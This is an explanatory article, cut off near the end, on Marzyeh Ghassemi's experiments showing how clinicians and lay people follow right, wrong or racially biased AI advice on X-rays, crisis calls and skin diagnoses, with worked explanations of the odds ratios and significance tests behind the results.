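# Marzyeh Ghassemi's studies of how clinicians respond to AI advice

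## Why researchers test the doctor as well as the software

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. The advice might be a proposed diagnosis for a chest X-ray, a warning of sepsis, or a recommendation to send the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has co-authored four studies of what people do with such advice when it may be wrong or biased. Developers usually test this software by itself, comparing its predictions with known answers. Ghassemi and her co-authors showed people the advice and recorded what they decided.

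The four studies, in order of publication:

- 2021: Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong, and found that many followed the wrong advice whether its label named an AI or a human radiologist. Susanne Gaube and Harini Suresh were equal first authors. Errol Colak, a radiologist in Toronto, and Ghassemi supervised the work jointly.
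- 2022: Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, moved to a fictitious crisis line, where racially and religiously biased advice swayed people when it told them what to do but not when it only flagged a risk. Hammaad Adam led the study, and Ghassemi was the last of its five authors.
- 2023: Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, returned to X-rays with advice that was always right, and found that physicians did better when arrows on the image marked the finding. Gaube was again first author, with Ghassemi and Colak at the end of the list.
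- 2026: Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a preprint, reported that explanations written by a language model drew lay people towards wrong AI diagnoses of skin conditions, while primary care physicians largely resisted. *Nature Medicine* published the study on August 4, 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, as Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* records. Xuhai Xu, of Columbia, led it. Ghassemi was the last of 24 authors.

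### The clinician as a safeguard

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) quotes the World Health Organization's principle for medical AI that "the final decision should remain with humans". The principle is appealing because software makes mistakes, and it means that a trained person reviews each piece of advice before anyone acts on it and that someone identifiable is accountable for the result.

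But the arrangement protects patients only if the clinician can tell good advice from bad. Suppose a program is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor working alone is right in 80. If the doctor accepts everything the program suggests, all ten of its errors reach patients. A doctor who rejected only those ten suggestions, and got eight of the cases right unaided, would raise the total to 98.

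The same point in symbols: let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *R* the clinician's accuracy on those cases, and *W* the clinician's accuracy on the cases where the advice is wrong. Then

accuracy of the pair = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *W*

Testing the software alone measures only *a*. To measure *R* and *W*, researchers have to give clinicians advice and watch how they respond. *W* is difficult to measure in an ordinary hospital, because good software is seldom wrong and nobody knows at the time which advice is wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant the errors. The 2021 and 2026 studies did this and measured both *R* and *W*, but the 2023 study included no wrong advice, so it could measure only *R*.

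A high *a* does not guarantee a good result for the pair. Sánchez's critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a stronger model would not by itself close the gap between how well the software performs alone and how well physicians perform with it.

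In other tasks, clinicians do benefit from the software's skill. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. He suggests the tasks differ because a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram with little effort by looking at the spot, while checking a fluently argued diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. He calls this a hypothesis, and neither trial tested it.

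If the software is more accurate than the doctors, their deference to it is arguably less worrying, because it will raise average accuracy. Gaube and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that patient outcomes may then improve overall. But a doctor who defers to the software won't catch its remaining errors, which is the human reviewer's job.

### Automation bias, and the opposite fault

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes two kinds of error that result: errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

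Sánchez's review has a medical example of each. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than in real use, so we can't infer much about routine screening from the size of the drop. The example of omission comes from an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, they caught a median of 71% when they worked unaided and 39% when they had the AI's prompts.

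Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point to mental shortcuts and the belief that the machine knows better as reasons people accept wrong AI advice. In an experiment they cite, 2,784 participants worked through AI-suggested annotations and corrected wrong ones less often when a correction took extra effort or when they held a more favourable view of AI. Ghassemi also points to the explanations given with AI advice. "We know that both AI and explainability methods can engage automation bias in humans," she told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article on the 2026 study. Explainability methods show users why a model made its prediction, and are usually meant to help people catch mistakes.

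Automation bias is a tendency that can lead to overreliance, the act of following wrong advice. Doctors can over-rely on colleagues too, so researchers need to compare AI advice with human advice before attributing overreliance to the machine.

Underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, also harms patients, but clinicians often have understandable reasons for it. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system used at hundreds of American hospitals. An outside evaluation found that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse or doctor who learns to dismiss these alerts will usually be right, but will also dismiss some of the 12% that are true. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found ten that described overreliance or related biases, and also found clinicians who distrusted the software or dismissed its alerts.

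Algorithm aversion means valuing or following advice less because it comes from a machine. It can cause underreliance, but a doctor may also reject good advice because they read the X-ray differently, regardless of who or what gave the advice. To isolate aversion, a researcher has to keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source. Measuring what people think of the advice separately from what they do with it also helps, since the two can differ.

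### What psychologists had found earlier

By 2021, studies of how people respond to advice from algorithms had produced mixed results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when avoiding them is a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment, a pattern they called algorithm appreciation. Gaube and colleagues review both findings in the 2021 paper and conclude that the response varies with the task and the person's expertise. For instance, people who knew the field well showed less algorithm appreciation.

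The earlier research did not settle how doctors would respond to AI advice. The finding about expertise implied that a radiologist would be less receptive to a machine's reading of an X-ray than an emergency physician would be. Research on anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by the first answer a person sees, suggested that a proposed diagnosis would influence both, since people tend to look for evidence that fits it. Most participants in the earlier studies were also not clinicians making decisions about patients.

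### How to read the experiments

All four studies randomly assign which version of the advice each participant sees. This spreads confident doctors, tired doctors and AI enthusiasts across the groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the advice. Adam and colleagues also randomised the patients. The same summary of a call to the crisis line might describe a white man to one participant and an African-American man to another, with every other detail unchanged.

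The cases were written descriptions or images on a screen, and no patient was waiting. This let the researchers show everyone comparable material, and in the X-ray and skin studies experts know the right answer. But Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based test captures the risk of a real decision poorly and leaves out the back-and-forth in which doctors normally exchange advice. Participants might be more careless than at work, or more alert because they know they are being tested, so the direction of the error is hard to guess.

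A factor is anything the researchers vary on purpose. With a between-subject factor, each participant sees only one version, and the researchers compare groups of people. With a within-subject factor, each participant sees every version, and the researchers compare each person's answers with one another, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. In the 2021 study, the accuracy of the advice was a within-subject factor, since every physician got six cases with right advice and two with wrong advice. The source of the advice was a between-subject factor, because the researchers feared that seeing the contrast between AI and human advice would prompt some physicians to adjust their ratings to fit their general opinion of AI.

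Several of the results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p* / (1 − *p*). An odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the event is more likely in the first condition.

The figure of 1.54 from the 2022 study compares clinicians' odds of calling the police for African-American men with their odds for white men, among clinicians who received instructions from a biased model. We can assume, for illustration, that these clinicians would call the police for 30% of the white men.

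- The odds for white men are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.
- Multiplying by 1.54 gives odds of about 0.66 for African-American men.
- Converting back, 0.66 / 1.66 is about 0.40, or 40%.

So an odds ratio of 1.54 does not mean "54% more likely". Here it means ten percentage points more, or a third more in relative terms. The answer also depends on the starting point: from a base of 5%, the same ratio gives only about 7.5%. (Strictly, the ratio describes a given clinician reading a given call, because the statistical model allows each clinician and each call its own baseline. Averaged over everybody, the shift is usually a little smaller.)

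The 95% confidence interval around that 1.54 runs from 1.06 to 2.25, which is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. In the same illustration, this corresponds to anything from 31% to 49% of African-American men, or from a barely noticeable disparity to a very large one. Because the interval excludes 1, the result counts as statistically significant. This is equivalent to a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least this far from "no effect" if there were truly no effect.

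That threshold can mislead anyone comparing two groups. In the 2021 study, radiologists rated advice with a human label 0.53 points higher on a seven-point scale than advice with an AI label, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.15. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the gap was 0.22 points, with a standard error of 0.16. The first result is significant (p = 0.001) and the second is not (p = 0.165), but this doesn't establish that radiologists are averse to algorithms and other physicians are not.

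Supporting that conclusion requires testing the difference between the two gaps, which is 0.53 − 0.22 = 0.31. The groups consist of different people, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.16²), or about 0.22. The difference is only 1.4 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.16). The radiologists may well be more averse, but these results don't rule out that the two groups feel the same way. Gaube and colleagues had planned in advance to analyse the groups separately, which is legitimate but doesn't test the difference between them.

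In the 2023 study, arrows on the X-ray raised accuracy by 5.66% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.41% among radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, but that does not show that the arrows helped the first group more. The p-value for the difference between the two improvements, estimated from these figures, is roughly 0.5. A direct test would have added an interaction term to the regression to measure whether the effect of the arrows changes with the physician's specialty. The published model has an interaction term for the arrows and the source of the advice, but not for the arrows and specialty.

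## Right and wrong advice, labelled as human or AI

For the 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues emailed hospitals in the United States and Canada and recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The researchers treated the radiologists as the task experts because internists and emergency doctors often look at chest X-rays but have far less training in reading them. Most participants were early in their careers, and 72% were aged between 25 and 34.

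Every physician reviewed the same eight cases online. Each case had a real chest X-ray, a short clinical history and advice consisting of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice. For each physician, two cases chosen at random came with a wrong diagnosis and plausible findings that would support it if taken at face value. Six radiologists from outside the team helped check that both the right and wrong versions were believable.

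Some physicians read that the advice came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. Both groups read that the source had a performance record on par with experts in the field, and the advice was identical.

For each case, the physicians then rated the advice from 1 to 7 on four questions: how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The average of the four was the quality rating. The physicians also accepted the proposed diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and typed in another.

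### What the label changed

Radiologists rated wrong advice a full point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.40 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice labelled as AI 0.53 points lower than advice labelled as human. The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance.

Diagnostic accuracy was 40.1 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice among radiologists, and 37.5 points lower among the others. The label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. Although radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower, they seem to have followed it about as often as advice labelled as Dr. Johnson's.

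Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought, perhaps because some gave the answer they considered socially desirable.

The label may also have affected decisions even though the experiment found no significant effect. A seven-point rating can register a slight change of attitude, but a choice between accepting and rejecting advice often can't. The published coefficients convert to an odds ratio of about 1.4 between the two labels in each group, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.9 to 2.2 for radiologists and 1.0 to 1.9 for the others. If the true ratio among radiologists were 1.5, enough to move accuracy from 50% to 60%, an experiment with this precision would detect it only about 40% of the time, by a rough calculation.

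Later findings differ on how closely attitudes and behaviour are related. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) analysed the decisions of 105 physicians, who each chose whether to treat 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly sorted the patients by whether they were highly sensitive or less sensitive to a drug. The sorting was wrong because the drug worked equally well in both groups. Although the physicians saw the outcome after every decision, the AI's classification still influenced whom they treated. Their judgements of the AI's reliability did not significantly predict their choices.

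By contrast, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that clinicians' prior attitudes predicted whether they accepted AI advice in 10 of the 11 studies that tested this. The count is imprecise because it combines trust in AI with clinicians' confidence in their own ability, but it makes it unlikely that attitudes and behaviour are generally unrelated.

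A label can also change what doctors do with information. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to judge whether fictitious patients had a urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a test signal. One group believed the signal came from an AI tool, and the other believed it came from a dipstick, the ordinary urine test. The two signals were equally accurate, but physicians revised their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI signal, and about a third of them largely ignored it. The AI group also prescribed antibiotics more often than the dipstick group after a negative result.

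This result doesn't directly contradict the 2021 X-ray study. Huang and colleagues compared the AI with a familiar physical test, while the X-ray study compared it with a colleague. Huang's team also measured shifts in probability, which are more sensitive than yes-or-no answers, and their physicians had already formed a view before they received the signal.

### How well the physicians told right advice from wrong

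The 40-point gap between accuracy on right and wrong advice is the best-known number from the 2021 study, but it is easy to misread without the two accuracies behind it. Both can be reconstructed from the published shares. Among radiologists, 28.3% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 27.5% rejected neither, so 44.2% rejected one. Their average accuracy on wrong advice was therefore 50%, and adding the gap gives about 90% on right advice. Among the other physicians, 17.3% rejected both and 41.7% rejected neither, and the same steps give 38% on wrong advice and 75% on right advice.

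| Calculated from the published figures | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
| Overall score | 80% | 66% |
| Score for accepting everything | 75% | 75% |

The last row follows from the scoring. Six of the eight pieces of advice were right, so a physician who accepted all of them without looking at the X-rays would score 75%. Radiologists scored about five percentage points higher than that, and internal and emergency medicine physicians scored nine points lower.

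Out of eight cases, the less expert group got an average of about 1.5 wrong by rejecting right advice and about 1.2 wrong by accepting wrong advice, so excessive deference explains only part of their errors. Radiologists got 0.6 wrong by rejecting right advice and 1.0 wrong by accepting wrong advice. These totals depend on the mix of cases, six with right advice and two with wrong advice. With more accurate software, rejected right advice would make up a larger share of the errors.

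Other researchers have found underreliance to be more harmful than overreliance. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees look for bleeding in head scans with and without AI advice. Rejecting correct advice hurt their performance more than following incorrect advice did. *Calibrating Reliance*, a study of more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, also found disuse of the AI to be the more common and consequential problem.

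*Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' short account of the 2021 study, reports that over-reliance was more pronounced among the less expert physicians. The table shows that these physicians did accept wrong diagnoses more often (62% against 50%), but that doesn't mean they were more inclined to agree with advice.

The accuracy gap measures that inclination. A physician who tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each diagnosis would score 50% on both right and wrong advice and show no gap, while one who accepted everything would score 100% on right advice and 0% on wrong advice. The two groups' gaps were 40 and 38 points, so they leaned towards agreement about equally. But the internal and emergency physicians were poor at telling right advice from wrong, accepting right diagnoses only 13 points more often than wrong ones.

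The scoring makes all of these figures less precise, because accuracy on wrong advice is actually the rate at which physicians rejected it. Any rejection counted as a correct diagnosis, whatever the physician typed in its place. A physician who rejected a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia and proposed a tumour that wasn't there would have scored a point. Accepting wrong advice with a "slight modification" counted as an error, even if the modification mentioned the real problem.

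### The missing comparison

Everyone in the 2021 study read the X-rays with advice. Gaube and colleagues chose this design on the grounds that checking a proposed diagnosis is a different task from producing one, and that doctors already get advice from one another. The design makes sense for comparing human with AI advice. But without unaided readings for comparison, the study can't show how much of the 40-point gap may have come from wrong advice lowering accuracy rather than right advice raising it.

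A pilot study of lung cancer detection, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, included the missing no-AI condition. Radiologists overlooked an abnormality 2.7% of the time without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% of the time when the AI wrongly reported that nothing was there, so nearly all of the misses after wrong advice were due to that advice. They raised false alarms 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, so more than half of the false alarms after wrong advice would probably have happened anyway.

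*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) took a more exact approach, comparing physicians' unaided answers with the ones they gave after seeing a language model's answer. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). In about a third of these cases, the physician switched to a wrong answer after seeing the advice, which is what most people mean by overreliance.

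Wrong advice almost certainly does some damage. Jackson and colleagues report that it lowered performance in nine of ten studies, including the 2021 experiment. How much of the 40 points is due to that damage is unknown.

### Who is "susceptible"?

Gaube and colleagues call a physician susceptible if he or she gave the wrong diagnosis in both of the cases where the advice was wrong. By this measure, 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians were susceptible. Two cases are too few to show that these physicians would follow wrong advice in general.

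If every radiologist had an independent 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both, 25% would reject both and 50% would accept only one. The actual shares were 27.5%, 28.3% and 44.2%. If the other physicians each had a 62% chance, 39% would accept both, and 41.7% did. Neither group's results differ significantly from what these equal chances would produce (p ≈ 0.17 for radiologists and 0.14 for the other physicians).

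In both groups, slightly more physicians were at the extremes than chance predicts, so some doctors are probably more easily led than others. The difference looks small, and one failure does little to predict another. Radiologists who accepted one wrong diagnosis also accepted the other 55% of the time, compared with 50% for radiologists in general.

Gaube and colleagues found that none of the traits they measured predicted susceptibility, possibly because each doctor's score could only be 0, 1 or 2 and was therefore mostly noise. Even with 20 cases of wrong advice per doctor, an individual's acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

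*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, offers better evidence that individuals respond differently to AI assistance. It helped some radiologists and harmed others. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

A second weakness of the label "susceptible" is that, without a comparison to readings done without advice, it doesn't distinguish physicians whom the advice misled from those who would have misread the X-ray anyway. In two of the eight cases, the problem was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss problems, and these cases had large gaps between right and wrong advice. Physicians who never thought to look there had no reason to reject the wrong diagnosis.

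### Anchoring, or reasonable deference

Gaube and colleagues point to anchoring to explain why so many physicians accepted wrong advice. The physicians saw the proposed diagnosis before they had formed a view, and it may have drawn their attention to features that fitted it. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before consulting a colleague, which gives them some protection against anchoring.

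The explanation is plausible, and previous research has found both anchoring and confirmation bias in radiology. But the researchers didn't test this explanation, because they never varied whether the advice came before or after the physician's own reading.

Ordinary deference would produce much the same results. Physicians were told in the instructions that the source performed as well as experts, and an emergency doctor who believed this had a good reason to side with it when unsure. The physicians' confidence fits this account rather well, since they often relied on wrong advice but felt less confident when they did. If anchoring had shaped what they saw in the image, one might expect them to feel confident in the mistake, so their doubt looks more like deference. The two accounts call for different remedies, because hiding the advice until the doctor has committed to an answer would reduce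 anchoring but need not change how much the doctor trusts the source.

### Right advice, with and without arrows

Gaube and colleagues reused the same eight X-rays in the 2023 study, with 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists, short of the 128 planned for each group. This time all the advice was right. Half the images each physician saw had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis, and the advice was again labelled as coming from either CHEST-AI or Dr. S. Johnson. The arrows also came from a human, a radiologist on the team, although the paper's title refers to "explainable AI". The analysis covers six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

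The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency physicians. This group reached 86.8% when the advice had both arrows and the AI label, close to the 88.0% that radiologists reached with Dr. Johnson's advice without arrows. The radiologists gained less, but they had little room to improve, and the arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a physician who agreed with everything would have scored 100% for accuracy. Physicians were more willing to accept a correct diagnosis when it came with arrows, but the scores can't show whether the arrows helped them see the abnormality or just made the advice more persuasive. The study also didn't show that advice helps, since every physician received it. The experiment therefore doesn't support the trade site AuntMinnieEurope's headline, *AI advice on x-rays improves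 interpretation among nonexperts*.

The results for the label were less clear-cut than in 2021. With both groups pooled, the odds of accepting advice without arrows were 2.10 times as high when it was labelled as AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59). For advice with arrows, the published coefficients imply a ratio of about 1.2. The label had no significant effect on accuracy within either group. These results count against treating the 2021 result as proof that the label makes no difference to decisions, though they are not firm evidence that doctors prefer AI advice.

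Radiologists' lower rating of AI advice did not recur in the 2023 study. The paper's abstract states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the difference in its regression was 0.03 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.77). Radiologists rated AI advice 0.02 points higher, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. The discussion section correctly reports no convincing evidence of a preference either way, so the study does not support the abstract's claim.

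To explain why the penalty disappeared, Gaube and colleagues compared ratings of correct, unmarked advice across the two studies. Human advice scored almost the same in both, at 5.28 and 5.26. AI advice scored 4.96 in 2021, when physicians also saw it make mistakes, and 5.28 in 2023, when they did not. The researchers take this as a sign that people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, as Dietvorst and colleagues had reported in 2015. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody randomised physicians between the two studies, which ran two years apart with different samples.

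In 2023, radiologists' ratings of advice again differed from their response to it, this time in the AI's favour. They did not rate advice labelled as AI any higher than advice labelled as human, but they were 0.32 points more confident in their diagnoses after receiving it. The researchers speculate that radiologists may assume the software analyses images differently, and so find its agreement more reassuring than a colleague's.

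The study did not test what arrows would do next to a wrong diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues avoided wrong advice because, with only eight cases, a few errors might have led physicians to dismiss the source entirely. They expected that participants would have failed to reject wrong advice. Evidence on cited sources, another form of support, suggests that this concern is justified. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time when they judged that none of its cited sources supported it, and 77% of the time when they judged that at least one did. Physicians who had been right resisted an incorrect answer 92% of the time when they saw no supporting source, but only 35% of the time when they saw at least one. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the answers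 with good support may have differed in other ways. In the 2026 skin study, Ghassemi and her co-authors did show explanations next to wrong diagnoses.

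## Telling clinicians what to do or only flagging a risk

The 2021 X-ray study assigned wrong diagnoses to cases at random, while Adam and colleagues studied errors that affect particular groups of people. They asked whether a model biased against African-American and Muslim men would bias its users' decisions, and whether the wording of the advice made a difference.

Ghassemi and her colleagues recruited 438 clinicians by emailing hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through Facebook, Reddit and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about men in a mental health emergency. For each call, the participant chose whether to send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Either choice can do harm, since a violent patient may endanger an ambulance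 crew, and police may endanger a patient who isn't violent.

The summaries described the man as Caucasian or African-American. Some also mentioned that he was Muslim, and the others did not mention religion. The researchers assigned both details at random for each participant and each call.

They also split the participants at random into five groups. The baseline group saw no AI advice. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased model, in one of two wordings. A prescriptive recommendation named the action to take, as in "our model thinks you should call for police help". A descriptive flag reported a danger but named no action, as in "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". Where the model would have recommended medical help, participants in the flag groups saw no flag. According to *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* (Nadis, 2022),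 participants did not know that the model might be biased.

The biased model was a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages. Adam and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on only 2,000 short sentences, which was enough to make it recommend calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The unbiased model was equally likely to recommend calling the police for each group.

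### Biased decisions from people who showed no bias

The table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. The ratios compare African-American men with white men, and Muslim men with men whose religion the summary left out.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
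| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Only the biased recommendations produced a statistically significant disparity, and they did so in all four columns. The result held when the researchers controlled for participants' race, gender and attitudes to policing.

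Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias against either group. That may be partly because the summaries stated the man's identity so openly. One said he had taken no drugs or alcohol because he was "a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that this wording did not. Participants may also have guessed what the study was about and answered more carefully.

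Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which 528 people chose job candidates whose names and memberships only implied their race. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one race, participants did too. If it recommended candidates of only one race, they followed its picks about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). These participants were not clinicians, but the experiment makes it less likely that the 2022 result depended on stating race outright.

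Biased advice can also keep influencing people after it stops. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, cite the crisis-line study as a starting point for their experiments. They had volunteers sort images of fictitious tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. The AI's labels were always wrong for one type of sample. In the first experiment, students with the AI misclassified on average 2.21 of the ten samples of this type, compared with 0.69 for students working alone. In a later experiment, participants went on making the AI's errors after its labels were removed. If clinicians behave similarly, a hospital can't undo the effects of a biased tool just by switching it off. Warnings may help, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they reduce the bias people pick up from an AI.

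### How the bias gets through

Adam and colleagues explain the difference between the wordings through adherence, which is how much a recommendation raises the odds that a person does what it says. Here, this is the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it, divided by the odds when it did not.

| Adherence | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
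| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |

An example with invented rates shows how adherence turns a biased model into biased decisions. Suppose clinicians call the police for 30% of the men when the model recommends medical help. With an odds ratio of 2.82, they would call the police for about 55% when the model recommends calling the police. Now suppose the model recommends the police for 70% of African-American men and 30% of white men.

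- For African-American men, clinicians call the police in 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 30% = 47.5% of cases.
- For white men, they call the police in 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 30% = 37.5% of cases.

The gap is ten percentage points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5. The clinicians in this example have no prejudice and give the advice the same weight whoever the patient is, so the disparity in the advice becomes a disparity in their decisions. With flags, the odds ratio of 0.87 means they call the police for about 27% of flagged men and 30% of the others. The overall rates are then 28% for African-American men and 29% for white men, so the ten-point gap is gone.

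Adam told Nadis that an instruction to call the police leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation". This is plausible, but the experiment did not record how participants reasoned. They may have weighed the flags and overruled the bad ones, or paid little attention to any of the flags.

### What flags cost

Good advice, like bad advice, lost some influence when it was given as a flag, as would be expected if people paid little attention to flags in general. Among clinicians, adherence to the unbiased model was 2.74 with recommendations and 1.57 with flags. From the same 30% starting point, a recommendation from the unbiased model would raise the rate of police calls to 54%, and a flag would raise it to 40%. Among non-experts, adherence fell from 2.87 with recommendations to 1.18 with flags, which is not significantly different from no influence.

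The non-experts therefore seem to have ignored flags from both models. The clinicians may have been more selective, since they followed the unbiased model's flags to some degree but not the biased model's. But the difference between those two adherence figures is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05, calculated from the published intervals).

Even if the clinicians were selective, they may not have been responding to the bias. Each clinician saw only eight calls and never the same call with a different identity, so the model's unequal treatment of the two races would have been very hard to spot. The biased model suggested police help more often overall, and according to Adam and colleagues, clinicians may simply have found that unreasonable. If so, they might not have resisted a biased model that raised fewer flags.

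The study also can't show how much patients would lose when clinicians ignore the unbiased model, because the researchers measured disparities and adherence but did not score the decisions as right or wrong. The model was unbiased only in the sense that it treated the groups alike. Such a model can still give poor advice, in which case weakening its influence would do no harm.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored the decisions of 35 emergency and trauma care providers on whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The providers had no AI support in some cases, a display summarising the patient's information in others, and a display that also gave a recommendation in the rest. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. Compared with no support, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the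 information and recommendation (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70), and 1.26 times as high with the information alone (0.79 to 1.98).

These results suggest that withholding recommendations can make providers less accurate, but the evidence is weak. The direct comparison between the two displays was inconclusive (odds ratio 1.44, p = 0.15). Accuracy also did not differ detectably between cases with right and wrong recommendations, so it's unclear whether the content of the recommendations produced the improvement. Many providers had chosen an answer before the recommendation appeared.

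The better wording depends on what the hospital knows about the model. If the hospital knows the model is accurate and fair, using flags loses some of the model's benefit. If it knows the model is biased, it should fix the model or stop using it. Flags are most useful when the hospital doesn't know whether the model is biased, which is common. US rules on software that gives a single recommendation may also affect the choice.

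### Comparing the two wordings directly

Adam and colleagues analysed each of the five groups separately, so the difference between biased recommendations and biased flags still needs a test.

The published confidence intervals are enough for an approximate comparison of the odds ratios. The calculation is the same as for the physicians' ratings in the 2021 study, except that it uses the logarithms of the odds ratios. The standard error of each log odds ratio is the difference between the logs of its upper and lower limits, divided by 3.92. *Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) describes the general method.

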